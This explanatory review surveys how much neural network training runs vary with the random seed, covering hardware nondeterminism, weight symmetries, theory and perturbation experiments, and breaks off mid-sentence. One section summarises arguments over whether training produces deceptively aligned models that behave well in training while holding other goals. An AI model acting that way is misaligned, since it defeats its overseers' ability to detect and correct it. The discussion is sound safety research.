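# How predictable are the capabilities and internal structures that emerge when a large neural network is trained again?

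## What varies between training runs, and what it would mean to predict the result

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer (the standard design for text), that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a rule for adjusting the weights. The model's abilities, such as translating or adding three-digit numbers, develop through training rather than being programmed in, as does the internal machinery that produces them. If developers made the same choices and trained a model again, how similar would its abilities and internal machinery be?

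The network's weights start at small random values, and training adjusts them in a loop. The network processes a batch of text and, at each position, gives some probability p to the token that really comes next. The loss is the average of −log p over the batch, so it falls as the network puts more probability on the right tokens. Backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little (the gradient), and an optimizer moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The Pythia models, an open family of language models, repeat this loop 143,000 times, with 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens in each batch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the family to ten runs at each of five sizes.

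A training run is one complete passage from starting weights to finished model. The configuration is everything the developer sets beforehand, such as architecture, size, data, batch size and learning rate, and the random seed is the number that determines the run's random choices. The basic experiment is to keep the configuration the same and change the seed. The seed variance of a measured property is how much it differs between these runs.

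### Where the randomness enters

The starting weights have to be random, or at least unequal. If every unit in a layer began with the same weights, they would all receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout training.

The order of the data is also random, and for language models the seed can change what the training sequences contain as well as their order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes what the seed controls in a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn built so that outsiders could check every step of its training. The seed determines which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document and the order in which each source's documents arrive. The software then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, so a new seed moves the cuts to different places in the documents. The Pythia software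 also shuffles the documents before it joins and cuts them, so two runs "on the same data" divide the same documents into different training sequences.

Dropout, which removes a randomly chosen share of the network's internal activity at each training step, was another source of randomness in older models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that BERT and GPT-2, two widely studied early language models, used a rate of 0.1, while no dropout is reported for recent open models such as LLaMA. In their own experiments, models trained without dropout performed better. Dropout therefore matters when interpreting older studies of repeated runs, but probably matters little for current pretraining.

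The last source of variation is the hardware, which no seed controls. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and can combine the pieces in a different order each time. Higher precision reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out. In training, most of this variation arises while the machine computes gradients, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

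These tiny errors are enough to make otherwise identical training runs diverge. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every other source of randomness held fixed agreed exactly on ordinary processors. But on graphics processors, their weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models gave noticeably different predictions.

Engineers can remove this last source of variation, and DeepSeek reports doing so with little loss of speed. Donaghy and colleagues went further and produced identical bits on different kinds of hardware, but training was about five times slower than with a standard setup. Exact replay lets someone confirm what seed 1 produced, but it doesn't help predict what seed 2 will produce.

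In small image classifiers, fixing all but one source of randomness leaves most of the variation between training runs. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 copies of a network for each source, varying only that source. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.22 for hardware arithmetic, and 0.26 when everything varied at once. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) finds a somewhat larger gap with far more runs, 4,000 per condition. In very short training, varying one source gave 25 to 40% less variance than varying all three (starting weights, data order and random alterations of the images). Each source alone therefore produces 60 to 75% of the total variance, and the three shares add up to roughly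 200%. Independent contributions would add up to 100%, so the sources seem more like alternative triggers for the same instability.

### Levels at which two runs can agree

Whether two runs "came out the same" depends on where one looks. From the coarsest level to the finest, researchers compare:

- loss on text held back from training;
- the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers;
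- individual answers, meaning whether the two models get the same questions right and make the same mistakes;
- behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, of a kind the training data did not contain;
- features, the directions or patterns of activity inside a network that stand for some property of the input, such as the language of a text;
- circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

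Training runs that agree at one level, such as overall accuracy, can still differ at the next, such as individual predictions. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers were all right about 90% of the time, give or take a quarter of a point, yet two of them picked different labels for 10.7% of the test images. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of images can disagree on at most 20%, and they would disagree on 18 or 19% if their errors were statistically independent. The runs therefore shared many of their errors, but far from all. The perplexity of their small language model, a rescaled loss, varied by about 0.2 around 75, while pairs of runs differed in 17.3% of their top predictions.

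Runs can differ even more on unfamiliar inputs. If the first noun in every training sentence is also the subject, then "make the verb agree with the first noun" and "make the verb agree with the subject" fit the data equally well, and no score on similar sentences can show which rule a given run learned. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, cites several cases in which runs learned different mechanisms and therefore behaved differently on edge cases. It also cites work in which the overall mechanism stayed constant across model sizes and stages of training while the neurons involved kept changing. Claims about the mechanism would have replicated there even though claims about specific neurons would not.

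### Same function, different weights

Comparing the insides of two networks has a difficulty of its own, which is that very different weights can define exactly the same function. Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Hidden unit j multiplies the input by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds bⱼ, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights aⱼ. The network's output is the sum of these terms, so reordering the hidden units leaves f the same for every input, provided each unit keeps its own weights and bias. Ten hidden units allow 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes both this permutation symmetry and a scaling symmetry. For some common choices of σ, multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by a positive number and dividing aⱼ by the same number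 also leaves f unchanged.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that permutation symmetry also holds in transformers, including the gated layers of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Attention heads, which select earlier tokens and copy information from them, can also swap places within a layer because the layer adds up their outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect head 5 in one run to correspond to head 5 in another.

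Transformers also allow rotations. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector, the residual stream. Many models rescale this vector by its size before each layer reads it, and a rotation does not change the size. In these models, one can rotate the whole space and compensate in the weights without changing the output. *ARO* (2026) states that the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, from the input embeddings through all the layers to the final output.

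Every comparison of internals needs a rule for what counts as the same, and the result can depend on that rule. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, blended the weights of independently trained GPT-2 models. They measured the barrier, which is the loss of the blend minus the corresponding weighted average of the two models' own losses. When they only reordered units, a barrier often remained. After they also matched the heads and rotated the residual stream, they found paths between the models with a low barrier or none.

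McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports a sharper case from copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different random seeds. He used sparse autoencoders, tools that learn a dictionary of features from a network's activity. When he compared dictionary entries directly, 98% of features matched across seeds. But a dictionary learned on one seed reconstructed another seed's activity worse than guessing the average would. After a single rotation, it did almost as well as on the network it was learned from. Whether the same pairs of models match therefore depends on the test. The results come from a preprint by one independent researcher and need replication, though the logical point holds without it.

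A permissive rule for comparing networks can make them look more alike than they are. A rotation in 512 dimensions, the width of those models, has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters, so some agreement may come from the fitting. Researchers can check for this by testing the alignment on activity it was not fitted to, and against a control such as an untrained network. Biderman and colleagues point to work in which sparse autoencoders produced plausible-looking features even for networks with random weights.

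### Whether, when and in what form

The induction head, a well-studied structure, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Someone training a new model might ask whether induction heads will appear, when they will appear (at which step or after how many tokens), and what form they will take, including how many there will be, in which layers, and exactly what they will do. A forecaster could be nearly certain that they will appear and roughly right about when, but have no idea what form they will take.

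Forecasts also differ in the information they use. Biderman and colleagues define predicting training as forecasting a property from the training setup before the run finishes, and ideally before it begins. This definition covers at least three distinct activities.

A forecast made from the training configuration gives the same answer for every seed, so its accuracy is limited by how much results vary between seeds. Such forecasts can be very accurate for loss, and developers routinely use scaling laws (fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data or compute) to plan large runs. Biderman and colleagues argue that nothing comparable exists yet for most capabilities.

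When training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different results, the best forecast available before training is a probability, such as a 70% chance that a run with a given configuration will acquire the ability. No single run can confirm or refute that forecast. An average score is not a substitute, because if runs fall into two groups, one that acquires the ability and one that doesn't, the average may not match any actual run.

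A forecast made early in a run uses that run's first checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The seed has already begun to affect these checkpoints, so the forecast can succeed where the configuration alone does not determine the outcome. Biderman and colleagues cite an example from memorization, in which a model's partly trained checkpoints were a better guide to what it would finally memorize than smaller, fully trained models. The drawbacks are that waiting for checkpoints reduces lead time, the interval between the forecast and the event, and that producing them takes compute.

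### Two meanings of emergence

The word "emergence" covers two different patterns in this literature. Emergence across scale means that small models lack an ability and large ones have it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, trace this usage to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who added that one cannot foresee such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. The stock example is three-digit addition: 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion. Later work found that some of these jumps turn into smooth curves under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, and how general that finding is remains in dispute. (Krakauer and colleagues would prefer to drop the usage. In complexity science a property is emergent when it allows a new, simpler description of the system, and an abrupt jump is neither necessary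 nor enough.)

Emergence during training means that an ability or structure appears within a short stretch of a single run. For example, induction heads form abruptly early in training.

An ability can appear suddenly as model size increases or as training proceeds, and neither pattern implies the other. It could appear suddenly during every run at every size, or develop gradually during training in larger models and be absent below some size. Variation between seeds makes jumps across model sizes especially hard to interpret. With one run at each size, a jump might mark a true threshold, or the chance of acquiring the ability might rise gradually with size and the larger run might have been lucky. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated runs at each size.

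### How many runs it takes

Suppose each run at some configuration acquires a property with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n runs show it is pⁿ. If 10 of 10 runs show it, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which p¹⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74. A recipe that fails one time in four would still give ten successes in a row about 5.6% of the time. By the same reasoning, if 0 of 10 runs show the property, the upper bound on p is about 0.26.

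| Runs | If all show the property, p is at least | If none do, p is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 299 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

One run shows that an outcome can happen but gives almost no other information about p. Ten runs of a language model take a lot of compute and still provide little evidence about a yes-or-no property, especially when the results are mixed. If 5 of 10 runs succeed, the two-sided 95% interval for p is about 0.19 to 0.81. Runs are more informative about continuous measures such as loss, because each one provides a number rather than one bit. Even so, if the values are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

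The bounds also apply only to what the experimenter varied. If all ten runs used the same data order, the bounds on p hold only for new starting weights with that order. Similarly, bounds from ten runs at 410 million parameters hold only at that size and don't limit p for a model a hundred times larger.

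## What theory says about whether runs should agree

Researchers can calculate how training will turn out for some simplified networks, but not for a full-size language model. In those simplified networks, the data affect the outcome far more than the random seed does. The arguments for expecting runs to differ are less formal, and many come from a debate in AI safety about whether training tends to produce deceptive models.

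### Deep linear networks

The easiest case to solve is a linear network. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a network whose output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two matrices learn differently because the gradient for each depends on the current value of the other.

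The relation between inputs and targets splits into independent modes, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the targets. A mode's strength s measures how much of the data it accounts for. In a small dataset of living things, for example, a strong mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

For one mode, let a be the strength of the connection from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the modes don't interfere with each other, gradient descent in small steps gives

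τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one over the learning rate. Now suppose that a = b, the balanced case, which is a reasonable approximation when the weights start small. Write u for the product ab. The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab), and since a² and b² both equal u,

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

Learning is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Integrating from the starting value u₀ up to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

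t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

In this formula, u₀ depends on the seed and s depends on the data. When s/u₀ is 10⁶, the logarithm is 13.8. A tenfold change in u₀ then changes the logarithm by 2.3 and the learning time by about 17%. Halving s from the same starting point, with u₀ fixed, makes the learning time 1.9 times as long.

A different seed is therefore unlikely to change the order of learning unless two modes are nearly equal in strength. Suppose one mode is twice as strong as another and both start at a millionth of the stronger one's final value. The stronger mode's starting value would have to be about 250,000 times smaller for it to be learned second. If the strengths differ by only 5%, halving the stronger mode's starting value is enough to reverse the order.

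The formula also implies that learning can be abrupt but predictable. With the same ratio of 10⁶, a mode takes 11.6 units of time (each τ/2s) to reach a tenth of its final strength and only 4.4 more to reach nine tenths. The loss would plateau and then improve suddenly, but the data almost completely determine the timing. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that smaller starting weights make the rise even sharper relative to the wait before it. A network with a single weight matrix has no such plateaus and learns all its modes at about the same time.

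These results assume convenient starting weights, so in the 2013 paper Saxe and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from ordinary small random weights. Competition between modes delayed learning somewhat, but the formula remained a reasonable approximation. It also roughly fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. Linear networks of this kind have no bad local minima, and every stable end point computes the same function, so runs that train for long enough should agree on every output.

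Two runs that produce the same outputs can still differ internally. The 2018 paper writes the trained weights as W₁ = Q√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Q⁻¹, where U, V and A describe what the network has learned and Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels in the product W₂W₁, so it doesn't affect the outputs. When the weights start small, Q is close to a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. Individual hidden units then do different jobs in the two runs, but the same items resemble each other in both. When the weights start large, Q can stretch some directions and shrink others, so which items resemble each other can also differ between runs.

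Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of networks. The pair that started from small weights ended with nearly identical similarity structure. The pair that started from large weights did not, although both of its networks had learned the same input-output function. So even in a linear network, whether two runs learn the same representation depends on the scale of the starting weights, which is part of the configuration.

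### Wide networks

Nonlinear networks are much harder to solve, but they simplify when they are very wide, because the randomness of individual units averages out. Take a network with one hidden layer and write its output as an average over N units:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x).

At the start of training, each unit's weights are an independent random draw. The output is then an average of N independent terms, one per unit, so its variance across seeds falls as 1/N. Going from 128 units to 4,096 cuts the variance by a factor of 32 and the standard deviation by a factor of about 5.7.

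In a very wide network, training preserves this agreement between runs. The units start to influence each other, but only through the network's overall error. The update to unit j depends on that unit's own weights and on the error, and the error depends on f, which is nearly the same in every run. Units with the same weights therefore get nearly the same update in every run, so the distribution of units after one step is again nearly the same. The same argument applies to each later step. In the limit of infinite width, the seed still determines which unit takes which role, but it does not affect the output or the share of units in each role.

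How developers scale the weights and learning rates with width affects whether a wide network learns new features. Under some scalings, each unit changes less during training as the network gets wider, so an infinitely wide network keeps its random starting features and learns only how to combine them. Under the maximal update parameterization, or μP, units learn new features at any width.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical size are close to the μP limit. They trained image classifiers and small language models at a range of widths and compared the loss, the outputs on individual test examples, the distribution of activity across units, the similarity structure of each layer, and the attention patterns. All of these converged as width grew. How much width it took depended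 on the task:

| Task | Width at which behaviour was close to the limit |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images), one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text), one pass | about 4,000 |

The largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288, so the last of these figures is within the range of real language models. But the required width grows with training time. On the harder tasks, networks of different widths had the same loss curve at first, then the narrower ones fell behind one after another. Wikitext-103 is also a tiny dataset by current standards, so a width of 4,000 may be far too small for a model that trains on trillions of tokens.

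Vyas and colleagues split the performance gap between narrow and wide networks into two parts. The first is variance due to the starting weights, which shrinks in proportion to 1/width and can be removed by averaging the outputs of several networks. The second is a bias that remains after averaging. The bias was much larger than the variance, so one wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones. This makes a repeated run easier to predict, because the bias is the same for every seed. The spread in loss between seeds was too small to see on their plots.

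Two things limit what the result implies for capabilities. First, Vyas and colleagues widened their transformers by enlarging each attention head and keeping the number of heads fixed, whereas developers usually add more heads of about the same size. A few dozen modest-sized heads per layer may be too few for the differences between them to average out. Second, the averaging argument works best for properties to which many units each contribute a little. Averaging does much less to keep a capability consistent between runs if it depends on two or three particular heads. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the infinite-width picture may also explain induction heads, but they did not test this.

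Repeated passes over the same data also weakened the agreement. When networks saw a set of 200,000 images many times, their performance on the training images did not converge at any width tried, although performance on new images did.

### Skills learned one at a time

Many of the capabilities that matter seem more like separate skills than like a smooth average. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a language model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that at any moment a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Each skill helps on some fraction of the text. If one ranks the skills from most to least often useful, the model assumes that the k-th has frequency

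pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

for some positive α, and that training acquires them in this order. A network that has learned the first n skills still pays for all the rest. Its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of pₖ over k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. Many sudden steps thus add up to the smooth curve that scaling laws describe.

Taken literally, the quantization model contains no randomness, so two runs with the same configuration should end with exactly the same skills. If training is slightly random, the model implies that runs should differ mainly in the rarer skills that a network of their size can only just learn. With α = 0.1, the 10th skill is 2.1 times as frequent as the 20th, so almost any seed should learn it first. The 1,000th is only 1.1% more frequent than the 1,010th. If a network has room or time for about 1,000 skills, small random differences in training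 could decide which of these two it learns, and the loss would be nearly the same either way. This is one reason why runs with nearly equal loss might have different capabilities.

The evidence for discrete skills is much stronger in toy problems than in language. Michaud and colleagues built a task out of many small puzzles that appear with different frequencies. Their networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the total loss fell smoothly. In language models, they could only look for candidate skills, by grouping tokens that produce similar gradients. Frequency probably isn't the only thing that determines when a skill is learned, because some skills are harder than others or depend on earlier ones.

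The puzzles in that task were sparse parities, which Barak, Edelman and colleagues had studied in isolation in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). The input is a list of n random signs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. With n = 50 and k = 4 there are 230,300 possible sets, and a guess based on only three of the four relevant signs does no better than chance. In training, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

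Barak and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from gradual progress, although it looks like a blind search that eventually gets lucky. The timing of a blind search would be close to unforecastable, because when an event has the same small chance at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about as large as its mean. In a simple case they analyse, the average gradient on each of the k relevant inputs has a size of order n^−(k−1)/2. This is tiny, but it is larger than the gradient on an irrelevant input by a factor of order n. Over many steps, the noise from individual batches largely cancels, while the small push on the relevant inputs accumulates. The loss barely changes until those weights are large enough to work together, but a measure of how far the weights have moved rises steadily well before the loss drops.

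On this account, repeated runs should make the jump at similar times, and an observer who tracks the right internal quantity could predict it. Transformers may go through a similar delay while they learn which tokens to attend to. But if training stops near the typical time of the jump, even a modest spread in timing will leave some runs with the skill and others with none of it.

### Path dependence

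In the theories described so far, the route through training matters little, except in near-ties. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) asked how generally this holds. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. If path dependence is high, small early differences lead to models that generalize differently, whereas training with low path dependence produces much the same model whatever happens along the way.

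They suggest mechanisms for both high and low path dependence. An early circuit that handles part of the task removes the error there, and with it the gradient that would have built an alternative. Whichever circuit forms first may therefore persist, which favours high path dependence. Grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only after much more training, may favour low path dependence. If a better circuit forms late and replaces the early ones, it no longer matters which early ones a run had. In a direct comparison described in a 2025 conference abstract, *Same features, different encodings*, researchers induced both grokking and steady learning on the same three small tasks. The title suggests that whether a network grokked or learned steadily affected how it encoded its features more than which features it learned.

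Hebbar and Hubinger also distinguish consistency between runs, where a finished model can be used to predict how another run will turn out, from consistency over time, where a half-trained model can be used to predict its own final state. They leave open whether the two trade off against each other. Deep linear networks show that a trade-off isn't inevitable, since a forecaster could predict a run's outcome from either another run or the run's own midpoint.

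The high-path-dependence view predicts that repeated runs will show real variation and perhaps form distinct clusters, for example if each model uses one of two possible circuits. It also predicts that one can tell by mid-training which cluster a run belongs to, and that the effect of a small change to the weights will fade, while a large enough change will move the run permanently to the other cluster. The low-path-dependence view predicts that final models will agree even if they differ midway through training. Commenters on the post objected to talk of a high- or low-path-dependence "world", because some training procedures are probably much more path dependent than others. This seems right, so the question needs to be settled separately for each procedure.

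A more mathematical version of the low-path-dependence view treats training as a kind of random sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard et al., 2020) compared the probability that gradient descent trains a small network to compute a given function with the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it, given that they fit the training data. The two were similar, which suggests that how often training finds a function depends mostly on the volume of weight space that produces it, and only a little on the path gradient descent takes. EleutherAI, a research group, has since estimated such volumes for random networks.

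This finding doesn't by itself imply that runs should agree, although people often use it as evidence for that. Suppose that, among the weights that fit the data, 70% of the volume produces rule A and 30% produces rule B. Even if gradient descent sampled those weights in proportion to volume, whatever path it took, 30% of runs would learn rule B, and two runs would learn the same rule only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). For runs to agree, the sampling has to be independent of the path and one function has to hold nearly all the volume.

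### The argument about deceptive alignment

The distinction between high and low path dependence became prominent because of an argument in Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Hubinger compares three kinds of model. An "internally aligned" model has the intended goal built in. A "corrigibly aligned" model aims to find out what its trainers want and do that. A "deceptively aligned" model has some other goal, and behaves well in training only because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later. He assumes training tasks so demanding that all three must fully understand what the trainers want, so all three behave identically in training. Which one appears then depends only on the tendencies of the training process.

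Under high path dependence, the argument is about which route is shortest and steepest:

1. Early in training, the model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment with a video game, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right.
2. Gradient descent improves these substitutes and the model's knowledge of the world side by side, because each brings diminishing returns.
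3. The model therefore comes to understand its own training while its goals are still imperfect. This makes internal alignment unlikely, since that route needs the goals to be perfect first.
4. The model would now score better if it acted on what it knows about its trainers' wishes. Gradient descent can replace its goals with a pointer to those wishes, which gives corrigible alignment. Or it can stretch the existing goals into long-term ones, so that the model cooperates for now in order to pursue them later.
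5. The pointer needs many small corrections before it picks out exactly the right thing, whereas stretching the goals is one short change with an immediate payoff. Gradient descent is more likely to take the short route.
6. A deceptive model scores equally well whatever its goal is, so gradient descent has no further reason to change the goal, and the arrangement is stable.

The second and third steps depend on the training objective. Hubinger accepts that a model might easily internalize a simple objective, such as predicting text, before it understands its situation. The fifth step seems the weakest, because it compares the lengths of two routes that nobody has measured. If the argument is right, repeated runs could well differ, because the order of steps 2 to 4 depends on timing, which a seed might change. A deceptive model's final goal would also be whichever substitute that run happened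 to have at the time.

If path dependence is low, the route training takes matters little, so Hubinger asks which kind of model is simplest and fastest. Internally aligned, corrigible and deceptive models all need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so he takes the difference in simplicity to lie in their goals. An internally aligned model has to store the whole intended goal, and a corrigible one has to store an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. He also makes this point by counting, since there is essentially one way to be internally aligned, more ways to be corrigible, and a great many ways to be deceptive. Speed, unlike simplicity, favours the other two kinds, because a deceptive model must spend extra computation working out that it should cooperate.

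One objection is that a deceptive model must also locate the trainers' wishes in its knowledge to imitate them, so it may not be much simpler than an aligned one. Hubinger's answer is that it can work out those wishes each time it runs instead of storing them in its weights. Whether training would favour this depends on how it trades simplicity against speed, which is unknown. If path dependence is low, repeated runs should all come out deceptive or all come out aligned. Hubinger thought low path dependence slightly more likely than high, but he considered both quite possible and said the truth might lie in between.

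### Can one count the possible models?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the step from "there are more deceptive models" to "training will probably produce one", because the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will fail to generalize. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 different functions fit the training examples perfectly. Almost all of these functions give mostly wrong answers to the remaining questions, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

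Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do exactly this. These networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training avoids such solutions, so it clearly does not pick at random among the functions that fit the training data.

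The usual reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted settings of the weights rather than functions, because training adjusts weights and many settings can compute the same function. If 100 bits describe a network's weights, a function that needs only 10 of them leaves 90 free, so 2⁹⁰ settings produce it. A function that needs 60 bits has only 2⁴⁰ settings. Counting settings therefore heavily favours simple functions, and it predicts that trained networks will generalize rather than produce nonsense. Several commenters on the essay argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are in this sense the same, and that simple long-term goals are still favoured.

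This answers the addition example, but it makes the original argument much weaker. Once possibilities are weighted by simplicity, the number of possible deceptive goals is not enough to show that deception is likely. Someone also has to show that deception is simple for a neural network. Belrose and Pope doubt this, arguing that networks favour functions that change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour in response to subtle cues. One commenter added that in the coin game, putting the coin in random places in a few percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue the coin. Others replied that such an agent is far too limited to scheme, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a model that could scheme would behave.

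In the addition example, if training picked uniformly at random from all the functions that fit the training data, two runs would give the same answer to a new problem about once in 19,999 tries. Runs that both generalize agree far more often, so training must have a strong bias that is the same across seeds. But that bias is only known to work when test questions resemble the training data. It may not determine which of two simple rules a run learns if both fit, such as "go right" and "get the coin", which lead to different behavior only in unfamiliar situations. Such a situation is hard to create when testing for deceptive alignment, because the hypothesis is that the model behaves well whenever it believes it is still in training.

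## How small differences between runs grow during training

Researchers can test path dependence directly by copying a network at a chosen step, changing the copy slightly, training both versions to the end, and measuring how much the final networks differ.

### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then repeated the training with one starting weight altered in its last binary digit, the smallest change a computer can represent (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). After one pass through the data, the two versions differed in accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. After three passes, one was 41.3% accurate and the other 30.9%, though both finished at about 90%.

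They repeated this 100 times, altering a different weight each time. Pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. This explains why each source of randomness has nearly the full effect on its own. In a linear classifier, one-bit changes did not alter any test predictions, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. On an easy task, recognizing handwritten digits, however, a one-bit change caused only about half the usual disagreement.

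Small differences also take time to have their full effect. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. In short training runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of test images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. After 128 passes through the data, the two rates were nearly equal, at 5.14% and 5.19%.

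### The loss barrier

Counting disagreements doesn't reveal whether two runs found different solutions or slightly different versions of one solution. For that, researchers often use the loss barrier described earlier, taking its highest point along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If the networks have weights A and B and L is the loss, this is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

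L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)].

Suppose the task is to compute the absolute value of x, using a network with two hidden units that computes f(x) = r(w₁x) + r(w₂x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. Network A has weights (1, −1) and network B has weights (−1, 1). Both compute the absolute value exactly, so both have zero loss. But the network halfway between them has weights (0, 0) and outputs 0 for every input. On the inputs 1 and −1, where the right answer is 1, its squared error is 1, so the loss barrier between A and B is 1.

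Swapping the two units of B makes it identical to A, and the barrier disappears. Permutation alignment applies this idea to large networks. An algorithm reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, and researchers then measure the barrier again. If the barrier vanishes, the networks had the same solution with the units in a different order. If it remains, the solutions may differ, or the algorithm may have missed a better ordering.

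Two networks with almost no barrier between them are linearly mode connected, and researchers say they are in the same basin. The two networks can still give different answers to individual questions.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out when a run settles into a basin. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They measured the barrier in classification error and treated anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier. When they made the copies before training began, every network except the smallest had a large barrier, with the blends doing no better than random guessing. But copies made slightly later ended in the same basin:

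| Network | Task | Training completed before the copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have affected the results. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for a full-length run from the point of copying, and the results did not change.

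Two solutions with a barrier on the straight line between them can still be connected by another path. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) describes earlier work that joined networks with different starting weights by simple curves along which the loss did not rise significantly.

### The chaotic early phase

In the experiments by Frankle and colleagues, the two copies received different data until the end of training, so the effect of an early difference was mixed with the effects of thousands of later ones. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of one difference by making a single change and then training both copies on the same batches with fully repeatable arithmetic. When they made no change, the copies finished identical.

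Their main experiments used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They made two kinds of change. A "batch" change moves the weights along the gradient from one extra batch of data, a direction that training might well have taken anyway. A "Gaussian" change adds random noise in all directions. The changes ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the size of the starting weights, and in the most extreme test they altered one weight only. They then compared the finished networks in four ways:

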